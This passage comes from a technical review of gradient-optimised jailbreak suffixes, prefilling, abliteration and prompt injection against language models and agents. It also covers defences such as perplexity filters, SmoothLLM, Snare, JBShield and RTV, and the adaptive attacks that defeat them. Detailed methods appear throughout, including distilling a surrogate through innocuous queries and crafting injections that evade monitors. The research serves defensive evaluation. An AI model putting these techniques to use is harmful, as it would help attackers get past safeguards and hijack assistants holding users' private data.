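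Angell and colleagues connect their results to the hypothesis that models are converging on the same representations, whatever their training data. If they are, suffixes should transfer more easily over time. But transfer got harder from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, perhaps because better safety training and filters outweighed any effect of convergence.

Suffixes may also transfer because they exploit a feature that chat models share. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made the collection of suffixes that SALSA learned from. According to Rajput and Subramanyam's description of their findings, the suffixes that work on the most requests are those that most strongly dominate the model's processing of the last few tokens before its answer. These tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn. All chat models have such markers, though they differ between model families.

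Adversarial images are much easier to optimise than adversarial text, so they would seriously threaten closed models if they transferred reliably. But in a 2024 paper, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues reported failing to find image jailbreaks that transferred between models that take both images and text.

### Training a surrogate to resemble the target

If similarity between models causes suffixes to transfer, an attacker can try to increase that similarity. Angell and colleagues took three pairs of open models from different families and trained one model in each pair on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, a process called distillation. In one pair, training Qwen2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42.

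To keep the surrogate from losing its safety training, they mixed in about 5,000 of its refusals to harmful requests. They never sent the target a harmful request.

They then ran GCG on each surrogate before and after distillation. For the target string, they used the harmful answer that the surrogate gave after they removed its refusal direction. Suffixes from the distilled surrogates transferred better in all three pairs, and the difference remained when they counted only suffixes that worked very well on the surrogate. They used the best checkpoint from each training run, which may overstate the improvement a little.

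This is stronger evidence than the comparison of 380 pairs, because the researchers changed the similarity and saw transfer change with it. It also makes the 2023 explanation for GPT-3.5 more plausible, since Vicuna's developers had in effect done the same thing by training it on ChatGPT conversations.

This experiment targeted only open models with no separate filters, so it doesn't show that distillation would work against GPT-5 or Claude. But the procedure doesn't require the target's weights. An attacker could collect the 52,000 answers through an ordinary interface, and because the questions are harmless, a provider would find those queries much harder to spot than thousands of refused prompts full of gibberish.

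## When an attacker who holds the weights would still use a suffix

Gradient attacks seem to work best on open-weight models, because an attacker can download the target itself and doesn't need a surrogate. That attacker still has a use for them when someone else runs the model, such as a company that has built an email assistant on it. Attackers who run the model on their own computers have less need for gradient attacks, because they have easier ways past its refusals. They can write the start of its answer, retrain it or remove the mechanism behind its refusals.

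### Writing the start of the answer

GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its answer with, say, "Sure, here is a poem about rain". Anyone who runs the model can simply put that opening into the answer and let the model continue from there, which is called *prefilling*. Let $x$ be the request, $s$ the suffix, $x^\star$ the opening and $y$ the rest of a useful answer. With a suffix, the probability of getting the opening and then the rest is

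$$p(x^\star \mid x, s) \cdot p(y \mid x, s, x^\star)$$

Prefilling guarantees the opening of the response and needs no search. If a suffix produces that opening 60% of the time, and the model then continues usefully half the time, the attack works 30% of the time. Prefilling would work 50% of the time, assuming the suffix has no effect on the continuation. A suffix can still do better if it also makes a later refusal less likely.

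The largest test of prefilling is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of the research organisation FAR.AI. They tried 23 kinds of opening, in five versions each, on 50 open models and 179 clearly harmful requests. As a control, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, to match the number of tries. An answer counted as a success only if two AI judges both rated it as strong help.

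The control mattered because one version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests at least once without any prefilling. With all the openings available, success was close to 100% on nearly every model. The exception among the large recent models was Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, at 75%. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

An attacker may need only one opening for all requests. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a large open model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers started each of its answers with the same short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

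GCG would get the same result more slowly than prefilling, which requires no optimization run. Kimi's announcement puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. If every pass used every parameter, a full GCG run with a 100-token prompt would take about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The hardware that needed 15 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than four days for a single request. Very large models often use only some of their parameters for each token, which would shorten the run.

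Prefilling doesn't always require the weights, because some providers let users write the start of the answer. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its developer's interface. The model refused every direct request, but prefilling succeeded 99.6% of the time after about two and a half hours of work by the attacker. A jailbreak already published for an earlier DeepSeek model took 15 minutes to apply and succeeded every time.

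### Changing the model itself

Retraining takes more work than prefilling, but the retrained model complies without special prompts. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of altering a model, most of which retrain it on new examples. They applied these methods to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method.

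They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which rates each from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complies. They considered only settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth, so a model that scored 50% before could score no lower than 45% after. Within this limit, at least one method brought every model's average harmfulness score above 0.74.

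The limit on lost ability matters because an attacker has little use for a model that complies but has become incompetent. When the researchers removed the limit and picked the most harmful settings, retraining cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

The study's main tests covered small models and allowed some loss of ability, so they don't show that anyone can make any open model comply without reducing its abilities. But preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93 after training on only 64 examples. The study also concerns models that have been taught to refuse. An attacker can extract much less from a model whose developer kept dangerous material out of the training data.

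Someone who doesn't want to retrain the model can remove the refusal direction from its activations, or make the equivalent change to its weights. Hobbyists call this "abliteration" and publish the altered models for download. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine used an abliterated model to write most of their openings. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, treats abliterated open models as a security problem in their own right.

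On Llama 2, removing the refusal direction was far more effective than the suffixes Cakar and colleagues optimised against it. A suffix therefore adds little for someone who runs the model, though it could still help with models that partly resist prefilling. Struppek and colleagues mention one attempt to combine prefilling with a gradient attack, but it covered only three small or outdated models.

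### Holding the weights without running the system

Changing one copy of an open model doesn't change the others. If a company runs Llama on its servers, an attacker who retrains Llama at home gets a compliant copy, but the company's copy still refuses. A suffix is only text, so the attacker can find one using their own copy and then send it to the company's model.

Using a suffix is worth the trouble when the attacker wants something that only the company's system can provide. The attacker's own copy can produce harmful text, but it has no access to a stranger's mailbox or bank account.

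| Who runs the model | Does the attacker have its weights? | What a suffix adds |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Yes | Very little, since prefilling and retraining are easier |
| A company, using an unchanged open model | Yes | A way to influence the company's copy, rehearsed with exact gradients |
| A company, using an open model it has fine-tuned privately | Only those of the original | The same, but less reliable |
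| A provider, using an open safeguard model to screen requests to another model | Those of the safeguard, and perhaps of the other model | A way past the screen, though the other model may still refuse |
| A device owner, using a model that the manufacturer installed | Sometimes | A way to influence apps through the emails or web pages they read |
| A provider, using a closed model | No | Only what transfers from other models or comes from a search with substitute signals |

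A provider may keep its main model private and screen requests with an open safeguard model, such as the one that *Claudini*'s agents learned to attack. The attacker then has exact gradients for the safeguard. However, the suffix stays in the prompt when it reaches the main model, and may confuse that model or fail to make it comply. If a suffix gets past the safeguard 80% of the time and the main model answers 5% of such prompts, the whole attack works 4% of the time, assuming the two outcomes are independent.

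### An email assistant

Suppose a company builds an email assistant on an unchanged open model. The assistant can read messages, draft replies and add labels. An attacker wants it to add the label "penguin" to a message. This harmless action stands in for something like forwarding private mail.

The attacker sends the user an email that contains ordinary text, an instruction to add the label, and a suffix. Later the user asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. The company's software puts its own instructions, the user's request and the emails into one prompt. If the model writes a command to add a label, the software carries it out.

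The attacker controls only the email, so they can't retrain the company's copy or write the start of its answer. But they can test each version of the suffix on their own copy by measuring the probability of the command, $a$.

What they don't know is the rest of the prompt. They can write $m$ guesses at it, $c_1$ to $c_m$, covering different instructions, requests and neighbouring emails, and minimise the average loss:

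$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(a \mid c_j, s)$$

This is the same idea as a universal suffix, except that the surroundings vary while the target stays the same. The table gives made-up probabilities of the "penguin" command for two suffixes and three guesses.

| Guess at the user's request | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's mail | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Tell me who wrote today | 0.02 | 0.25 |
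| Draft a reply to the last message | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| **Average loss** | **2.78** | **1.40** |

The search ranks suffix B above suffix A. If the three requests are equally common, B works 25% of the time and A works 21%. A is twice as good as B when the user asks for a summary, but almost useless for the other two requests.

A real attacker would probably choose a different target text, since Hofer and colleagues had more success with a sentence agreeing to the instruction than with the code for the command. The attacker could also check some of their guesses by opening an account with the company and testing the email on their own mailbox.

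An attacker who holds the weights might not choose a suffix at all. GCG succeeded in only about a quarter of Hofer and colleagues' attempts to hijack agents, and readable injections did better. In tests, attackers have hijacked email assistants without the model's weights. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security found in 2025. One email planted instructions that the assistant carried out when the user later asked about something else, and private data leaked through an image that the software loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

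### A model on millions of phones

Researchers have used an optimised trigger against a model on consumer devices in at least one documented case. Recent Apple phones and computers contain a small language model that apps can call through the operating system. *Rotten Apples*, from the research lab of RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, describes an attack that reaches this model through the emails or web pages an app passes to it.

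The researchers used a "Neural Exec", a string of gibberish placed before and after an instruction and optimised to work with any instruction. The attacker can therefore change the instruction without optimising a new string. The string also works in the middle of ordinary text. The model's replies still had to get through Apple's filters, so the researchers added a separate trick that disguised the wording from the filters but displayed it normally on screen.

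They tested this on 100 prompts. Each combined a random task for the app, an offensive sentence for the model to produce and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The attack, hidden in the paragraph, succeeded 76% of the time. RSAC reports only this combined result, so it isn't clear how much the optimised trigger contributed or how well a plain instruction would have worked in its place.

It is also unclear whether the researchers had the model's weights. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* says that, as far as they could tell, users and apps couldn't read the weights directly. Neither article names the model they used to optimise the trigger. If they used a different model from the one they attacked, this was a transfer attack.

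Outsiders could probably have run the search for a suffix on Apple's own model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit that members of its developer programme could download. It included the base model's files and code to run and train the model on a Mac or a Linux machine with a graphics processor. Training an add-on involves backpropagation through the model, which is also how an attacker gets the gradient for a suffix. Apple has ended the toolkit and gives no reason for doing so. The last version doesn't work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems.

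RSAC estimates that at least 200 million devices could run the model by December 2025, and that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using apps exposed to the attack. RSAC extrapolated the second, rougher figure from the number of App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. It saw no sign that anyone had used the attack.

The researchers told Apple in October 2025, and Apple released protections in March 2026. A company can respond this way if it runs the model itself or can update the devices that run it, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

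### When the company fine-tunes its copy

A company that builds on an open model often fine-tunes it on private data. An attacker who knows which open model the company used has the weights of a model closely related to the target, but not the target's own weights.

The two may differ by surprisingly few numbers. A common method called LoRA freezes the original weights $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

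$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Apple's toolkit used this method to let each app have its own add-on to the shared model.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker's success rate falls when they have only the original model and not the fine-tuned version they are attacking. They fine-tuned each of eight open chat models on five public datasets, including general instructions, programming and school maths, then attacked the fine-tuned versions with 100 AdvBench requests. The table shows the average success rate and the range across the eight model families.

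| Attack | What the attacker has | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on the fine-tuned model | The target's weights | 30–70% | 50% |
| GCG on the original model | The original's weights | 9–40% | 22% |
| GCG on several other models | Unrelated weights | 1–40% | 13% |
| Probe-guided projection (PGP) | The original's weights and the attacker's own fine-tuned copies | 63–89% | 76% |

Private fine-tuning more than halved GCG's success rate, but knowing the original model still helped. Suffixes from that model worked better than those from unrelated models in six of the eight families.

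Tan, Wen and colleagues propose PGP, a method for recovering some of the lost knowledge. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the original model on other data and records which jailbreaks work on both the original and each copy. They then train a simple classifier to predict, from the original model's activations, whether a jailbreak will work on both. For copies of Llama 2 7B, classifiers using activations from the deeper layers were right about 75% of the time or more on a fine-tuned model left out of their training.

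Each classifier provides a direction $u_k$ in the space of activations, along which jailbreaks become more likely to carry over to copy $k$. Another direction, $u_0$, marks success on the original model. If adding a suffix moves the activations by $\Delta h$, the attacker looks for the suffix with the highest value of

$$\Delta h \cdot u_0 + \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \Delta h \cdot u_k$$

where $M$ is the number of copies and $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to carrying over. The search averages this over several layers. The main version changes words at random and keeps the best results, so it needs the model's activations but not its gradient.

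PGP beat GCG because it has a different objective and a starting pool that can include hand-written jailbreak phrases. The table therefore doesn't show that an attacker is better off without the target's weights. The test also favoured PGP somewhat, because the researchers had made the attacker's copies in the same way as the target. A company's private data might change the model in ways that the attacker's copies don't reflect.

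Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning models, even on harmless data, made them more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes an open model may therefore make the attacker's copy a less accurate match for its model, but also make its model easier to attack.

A company can also fine-tune its copy specifically to disrupt suffix searches. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this to three open models using rank-8 LoRA, which changes a small share of the weights. Five kinds of suffix attack produced harmful answers about 8% of the time on the altered models, compared with 53% on the unaltered ones. An attacker therefore can't assume that a lightly fine-tuned copy responds to suffixes as the original does.

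## Defences against optimised suffixes and how they are tested

Defences against optimised suffixes include fine-tuning the model to disrupt suffix searches, screening prompts for gibberish, scrambling prompts before the model reads them, and training the model to withstand attacks. Many of these defences looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests, which often used attacks designed without the defence in mind. Most did much worse once attackers took the defence into account.

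### Filtering out gibberish

Because GCG doesn't select for readable text, a language model gives most suffix tokens a very low probability. *Perplexity* measures this over a whole prompt of $L$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_L$:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Suppose a 10-token request has a perplexity of 30, and the attacker adds 20 suffix tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to about 1,400, and a filter with a threshold of 500 would reject it.

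An attacker can hide the suffix in longer text. With 200 ordinary tokens instead of 10, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 51. A windowed filter checks short stretches of the prompt separately, so it would still find a stretch with a perplexity of 10,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both filters soon after GCG appeared. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every AdvBench request without a suffix. The windowed filter caught all the GCG prompts on five open models, and the plain filter missed 1% on one model. But the plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary, harmless instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. A provider could hardly refuse that many, though it could send them for further checks.

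Jain and colleagues then attacked their own filters by adding perplexity to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, nearly all prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the suffix worked hardly better than no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 let more prompts through, but 68% still failed the windowed filter. An attacker working with images would expect to pass a filter and still make the attack work easily. GCG could not do both, so in 2023 filtering held up even against an attacker who knew about it.

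### Fluent attacks

The filter worked because GCG was poor at producing fluent text. Like GCG, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) tests many swaps and keeps the best, but it gets the candidates from a diffusion language model instead of a gradient. Such a model learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text from the words on both sides, so its suggestions usually fit the surrounding text.

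The prompt starts as 80 blanks. At each step, the attacker picks a quarter of the positions, takes the diffusion model's 32 most likely tokens for each, and tests a tenth of the resulting 640 options. The target model can't process blanks, so for each option the diffusion model fills in the rest of the prompt with a rough draft. The attacker scores each draft by the target's loss plus a penalty for high perplexity, then keeps only the tested token from the draft with the lowest score.

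The table shows success rates on 48 JailbreakBench requests. The perplexity filter rejects any prompt with a higher perplexity than 90% of ordinary chat prompts. The guard is a small version of Llama Guard. For that column, the attacker added a penalty for prompts the guard would flag.

| Target | GCG | GCG, perplexity filter | GCD | GCD, perplexity filter | GCD, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
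| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 0% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 85% | 85% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 0% | 71% | 71% | 65% |

The perplexity filter stopped GCG completely but had no effect on Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD). The comparison without a filter is less fair because GCD's attacker collected at least eight candidate prompts per request and had other models pick the best, an advantage that also explained most of RAILS's lead over GCG. The comparison also uses GCG's 0% score on a compressed copy of Llama 3 8B, although GCG scored 25% on the uncompressed version.

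GCD's scores are the same with and without the filter because the attacker used the perplexity penalty both times, so they don't show how much requiring fluent text reduces the success rate. Producing fluent text also takes more computation, since the attacker has to run a second model, with 7 billion parameters, and optimise 80 tokens instead of 20. When the attack also had to get past the guard, its success rate fell on three of the four models. GCD also needs the target's log-probabilities for text the attacker chooses, which few closed models still provide.

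Making a suffix fluent does not help it evade a filter that checks the model's answer instead of the prompt. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that, in tests on 13 models, screening answers with a larger Llama Guard model cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 8.5%. The filter blocked about the same share of answers whatever kind of suffix had produced them. To get past such a filter, an attacker has to change how the answer looks, as researchers did when they attacked Apple's on-device model.

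### Changing characters at random

According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix often cuts its success rate by more than a factor of ten. A likely reason is that one changed character can make the tokeniser split the text differently, which replaces several carefully chosen tokens at once. The search also never tests whether a suffix still works after such changes.

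*SmoothLLM* (2023) turns this into a defence. The provider makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge then marks each answer as a jailbreak (1) or not (0), and the provider takes a vote:

$$V = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{JB}(\text{LLM}(Q_j)) > \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

Here $Q_j$ is the $j$-th altered copy. The user gets one of the answers that agree with the majority, so the attack does no harm if it still works on only one copy.

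Suppose a suffix has 100 characters and stops working if five or more change. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, the suffix survives in 2.4% of copies. With six copies, the attacker needs it to survive in at least four to win the vote, which happens about five times in a million. But an attack that works on 80% of altered copies succeeds 90% of the time under the same vote, so voting makes it slightly more effective.

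SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes a stricter version of this fragility. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) defines a suffix as "k-unstable" if every suffix that differs from it in at least $k$ characters fails. Taken literally, the assumption does not hold if two working suffixes of the same length differ in at least $k$ characters.

Du and colleagues compared many defences in their paper on Snare. The table shows a few of their results, with GPT-4o as the judge. The AutoDAN attack produces readable prompts. The last two rows use the template and random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

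| Attack | Target | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna 13B | 71% | 9% | 2% |
| GCG | Qwen2.5 7B | 28% | 4% | 10% |
| AutoDAN | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| Template and search | Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 94% | 80% |
| Template and search | Llama 3 8B | 85% | 85% | 3% |

Both defences work well against GCG and do almost nothing against AutoDAN. The large difference between the last two rows probably reflects how much each attack depended on the suffix. If the readable template was enough to break Qwen2.5, scrambling the suffix wouldn't matter much.

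SmoothLLM gives ordinary users slower and worse answers. In Du and colleagues' tests, it added an average of 39 seconds per prompt. If it changes 10% of characters, a five-letter word has only a 59% chance of staying intact, and a changed digit in a sum or a date may go unnoticed. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes altering the prompt in ways that keep its meaning. Researchers still test attacks against the original SmoothLLM. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) describes running a new attack against both a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM with six copies.

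### Training the model to resist

Filters and scrambling leave the model itself unchanged. Adversarial training instead teaches it to give the right answer even under attack. For images, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low on the worst small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} \, \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

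In adversarial training, the inner maximum is an attack on the current weights, so the developer has to run a new attack for every training example. For images, one to five gradient computations per attack can be enough. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, which makes adversarial training with GCG impractical.

Developers of language models often train on attacks prepared in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that this repeats a mistake made with image classifiers, which also failed against new attacks after being trained on a fixed set. It reports tests of two well-known defences of this kind, circuit breakers and Meta SecAlign.

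Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its own activations when harmful content begins to form. They held GCG to a 2% success rate in Geisler and colleagues' tests, but this reflected the limits of GCG. A stronger attack, in which an attacker model learned from the defended model's responses, reached 100% on HarmBench requests. Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield* that an earlier attack on the embeddings had also reached 100%, after three changes to the version that the defence's developers had used.

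Meta SecAlign, the version of Llama 3.3 trained against prompt injection, receives untrusted text in a separate part of the prompt. Its training examples contain injections built from templates. AgentDojo's standard injection, which is the same for every model, succeeded 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 35% of the time against ordinary Llama 3.3. When an automated search rewrote the injection in response to feedback, the success rates rose to 96% and 100%. The training still made the search harder, raising the typical number of queries needed for a successful attack from 14 to 37. The gradient-based attack that *Claudini*'s agents wrote succeeded every time against Meta SecAlign.

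Google has used similar training on a closed model, Gemini 2.5. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning the model on attacks made it harder to hijack without noticeably hurting its other abilities. They say this training is clearly not enough by itself, because nobody can list all possible attacks. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

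### Misleading the search

Some defences stop an attack by making the gradient unhelpful to the attacker, which researchers call *gradient masking*. The inputs that fool the model may still exist, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted at a leading conference that year. Each defence was supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

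A defence can mask the gradient by including a step with no useful derivative, by changing the input at random so that any single gradient is misleading, or by running such a long chain of computations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

Rounding is a simple example of the first. If a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest 10, raising a pixel from 52 to 52.1 changes nothing, so the exact gradient is zero. But the rounded picture $g(x)$ is close to the original $x$, so the attacker can run the rounding normally and pretend, on the backward pass, that it isn't there:

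$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

Against randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Similarly, an attacker could target SmoothLLM by scoring each suffix on its average loss over several scrambled copies, to look for one that still works after scrambling. This would take several times the computation.

Adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking. It kept a classifier's accuracy at 47% under attack, while accuracy fell to zero with several of the other defences.

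Another warning sign that Athalye and colleagues list is that attacks without the gradient do better than attacks with it, which shouldn't happen if the gradient is useful. This is a poor test for language models, because TAP and PAIR often beat GCG on models with no defence. Random swaps can also work about as well as gradient-guided ones, so masking the gradient is a weaker defence for language models, and stopping GCG requires changing the loss itself.

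Snare tries to change both. Du and colleagues choose 100 rare "trap" tokens and fine-tune the model with four aims:

- Putting a trap token into a random suffix should lower the attacker's loss, so the search drifts towards traps.
- The gradient should rank at least one trap token above every ordinary token.
- The loss with a trap token should still stay above a set level, so the suffix doesn't make the model comply.
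- With a trap token, a harmless answer that isn't a refusal should be more likely than the harmful one. An attacker who only checks for refusal phrases then stops too early.

A successful suffix may also contain enough trap tokens for the provider to recognise it. Du and colleagues' headline success rate of 1% excludes these traceable jailbreaks. With them included, 8% of attacks produced harmful answers. They traced 109 of the 124 jailbreaks, including all 91 from an attack called Transfer but only 18 of the 33 from the other four attacks. Transfer still got harmful answers on 30% of its attempts, so Snare depends on the provider checking for traps before it sends the answer.

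Du and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the traps. They ran GCG on Qwen2.5 7B with some or all of the trap tokens forbidden, with a penalty for using them, and with up to 4,000 steps. None of these attacks succeeded, while ordinary GCG had broken the unaltered model on 28% of requests. However, only 20% of ordinary GCG prompts on the defended model contained a trap token, and forbidding every trap made no difference. The traps therefore explain little of the protection, and the fine-tuning must also make harmful answers harder to force in some other way. All the adaptive tests used GCG on one model, so they give little evidence of how Snare would do against a different kind of search.

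### A detector and the attack built for it

JBShield, another defence, reads the model's activations and gives each prompt two scores, one for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. It doesn't mask the gradient. The JBShield paper reports a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B for GCG attacks adapted to evade the defence, but it doesn't describe the exact loss used in those attacks.

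Derya and Sunar designed adaptive attacks against JBShield. The first used GCG only to weaken the refusal direction. JBShield caught almost all of those prompts, and 6% of the suffixes succeeded. The second attack lowered only the toxic score. Since JBShield flags a prompt only when both of its scores are high, this was enough to get past it, and half the suffixes produced a harmful answer. The final attack combined the two goals and succeeded with 53.4% of its suffixes.

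That last improvement is smaller than it looks, because the combined search produced a suffix for 88 of 100 requests and the simpler one for 94, so each search broke about 47 requests. JBShield's weak point was its rule that both scores must be high. It also has a second stage that alters the model's activations when it detects a problem, and with this stage active the combined attack's success rate fell to 30.7%.

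They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations line up with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, $f(x)$. It compares this list with those of ordinary prompts, using a distance that takes account of how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together:

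$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. RTV computes a prompt's distance from harmless prompts and from plainly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. It can let plainly harmful prompts through because the model refuses them anyway.

With the threshold set to flag about 5% of normal prompts, RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. It caught 88% of ordinary GCG prompts, but only 58% of PAIR's readable ones. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, and their best attempt succeeded on 7% of requests. The suffix has to move the activations away from the refusal pattern of a normal prompt to break the model, but keep them close to that pattern to evade RTV.

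RTV has been tested more seriously than most defences, but its own developers ran the test, and on a single model. Most of the searches reached their 600-step limit without success, so longer searches might do better. Derya and Sunar also leave open whether RTV would withstand an attack on the embeddings.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The broadest test of this kind is in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by a team that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team tested 12 published defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to work. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the chosen attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

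The researchers used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack was ordinary GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model wrote a prompt, received the defended model's response and a score, and tried again up to five times. Training then updated the attacker's weights to favour prompts that had scored well. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to improve injections drawn from a pool, and another model rated the results. For the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

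| Attack | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | RPO, an optimised protective instruction | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | RPO | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | StruQ, which trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
| Search | Seven defences around Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71–99% |
| Search | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| People | 29 combinations of task, model and defence | 100% |

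The gradient attack did almost as well as reinforcement learning in the one case where the researchers tried both, but one comparison isn't enough to rank them. The researchers used the gradient attack only once because they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable, and they recommend methods that work with whole pieces of text. The reinforcement learning attack was not black-box against RPO and circuit breakers, because its score included the probability of the target string.

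On the same 29 combinations, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the human competitors, because a combination counted as broken if any of them broke it, while the search had a single run. The best of the three people who attempted all 29 broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

The attacks' success also depended on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without any defence and between 47% and 81% with one. The standard injection never worked on that model, with or without a defence, so testing with it alone would have made all these systems look equally safe. Some defences also interfered with the agent's normal work. PIGuard, a detector that limited the search to a 71% success rate with Gemini, cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

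Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise the same material, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. On Llama 3.3, a search for injections that did not use this information succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers explained the design to the model writing the injections, it soon added a line telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the instruction, and the success rate rose to 95%.

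### Testing a closed model from the inside

A company that keeps its weights private can still run GCG, or any of the stronger gradient attacks, on its own model, with no query limits and no need for a surrogate. This is useful even if outsiders never see a gradient, because the company could also find any suffix that they could find by other means. Testing this way also shows how well the model would resist these attacks if someone stole the weights.

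Shi and colleagues describe attacks that Google DeepMind runs continually against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Their threat model gives the attacker only black-box or grey-box access. The attacker must write an injection without knowing the user's request or the private data it is meant to steal. The tests run on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products. The threat model is realistic for an outsider, but an outsider with a better signal or a better search method might succeed where these attacks fail.

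*The Attacker Moves Second* states that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust". A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that a particular search, with its objective and amount of computation, didn't find one. For example, an attack with a true success rate of 3% would still fail on all of 100 requests about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Observing 100 failures in 100 attempts therefore makes a rate much above 3% unlikely for the same attack on similar requests, but sets no limit on the success rate of a better attack.

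Attacks on the embeddings can give stronger evidence of robustness, because typed tokens are only some of the inputs they can try. If no sequence of embeddings of a given length could break the model, no typed suffix of that length could either. In practice, a search can't rule out every sequence, and finding one that works doesn't mean that a typed suffix would work too.

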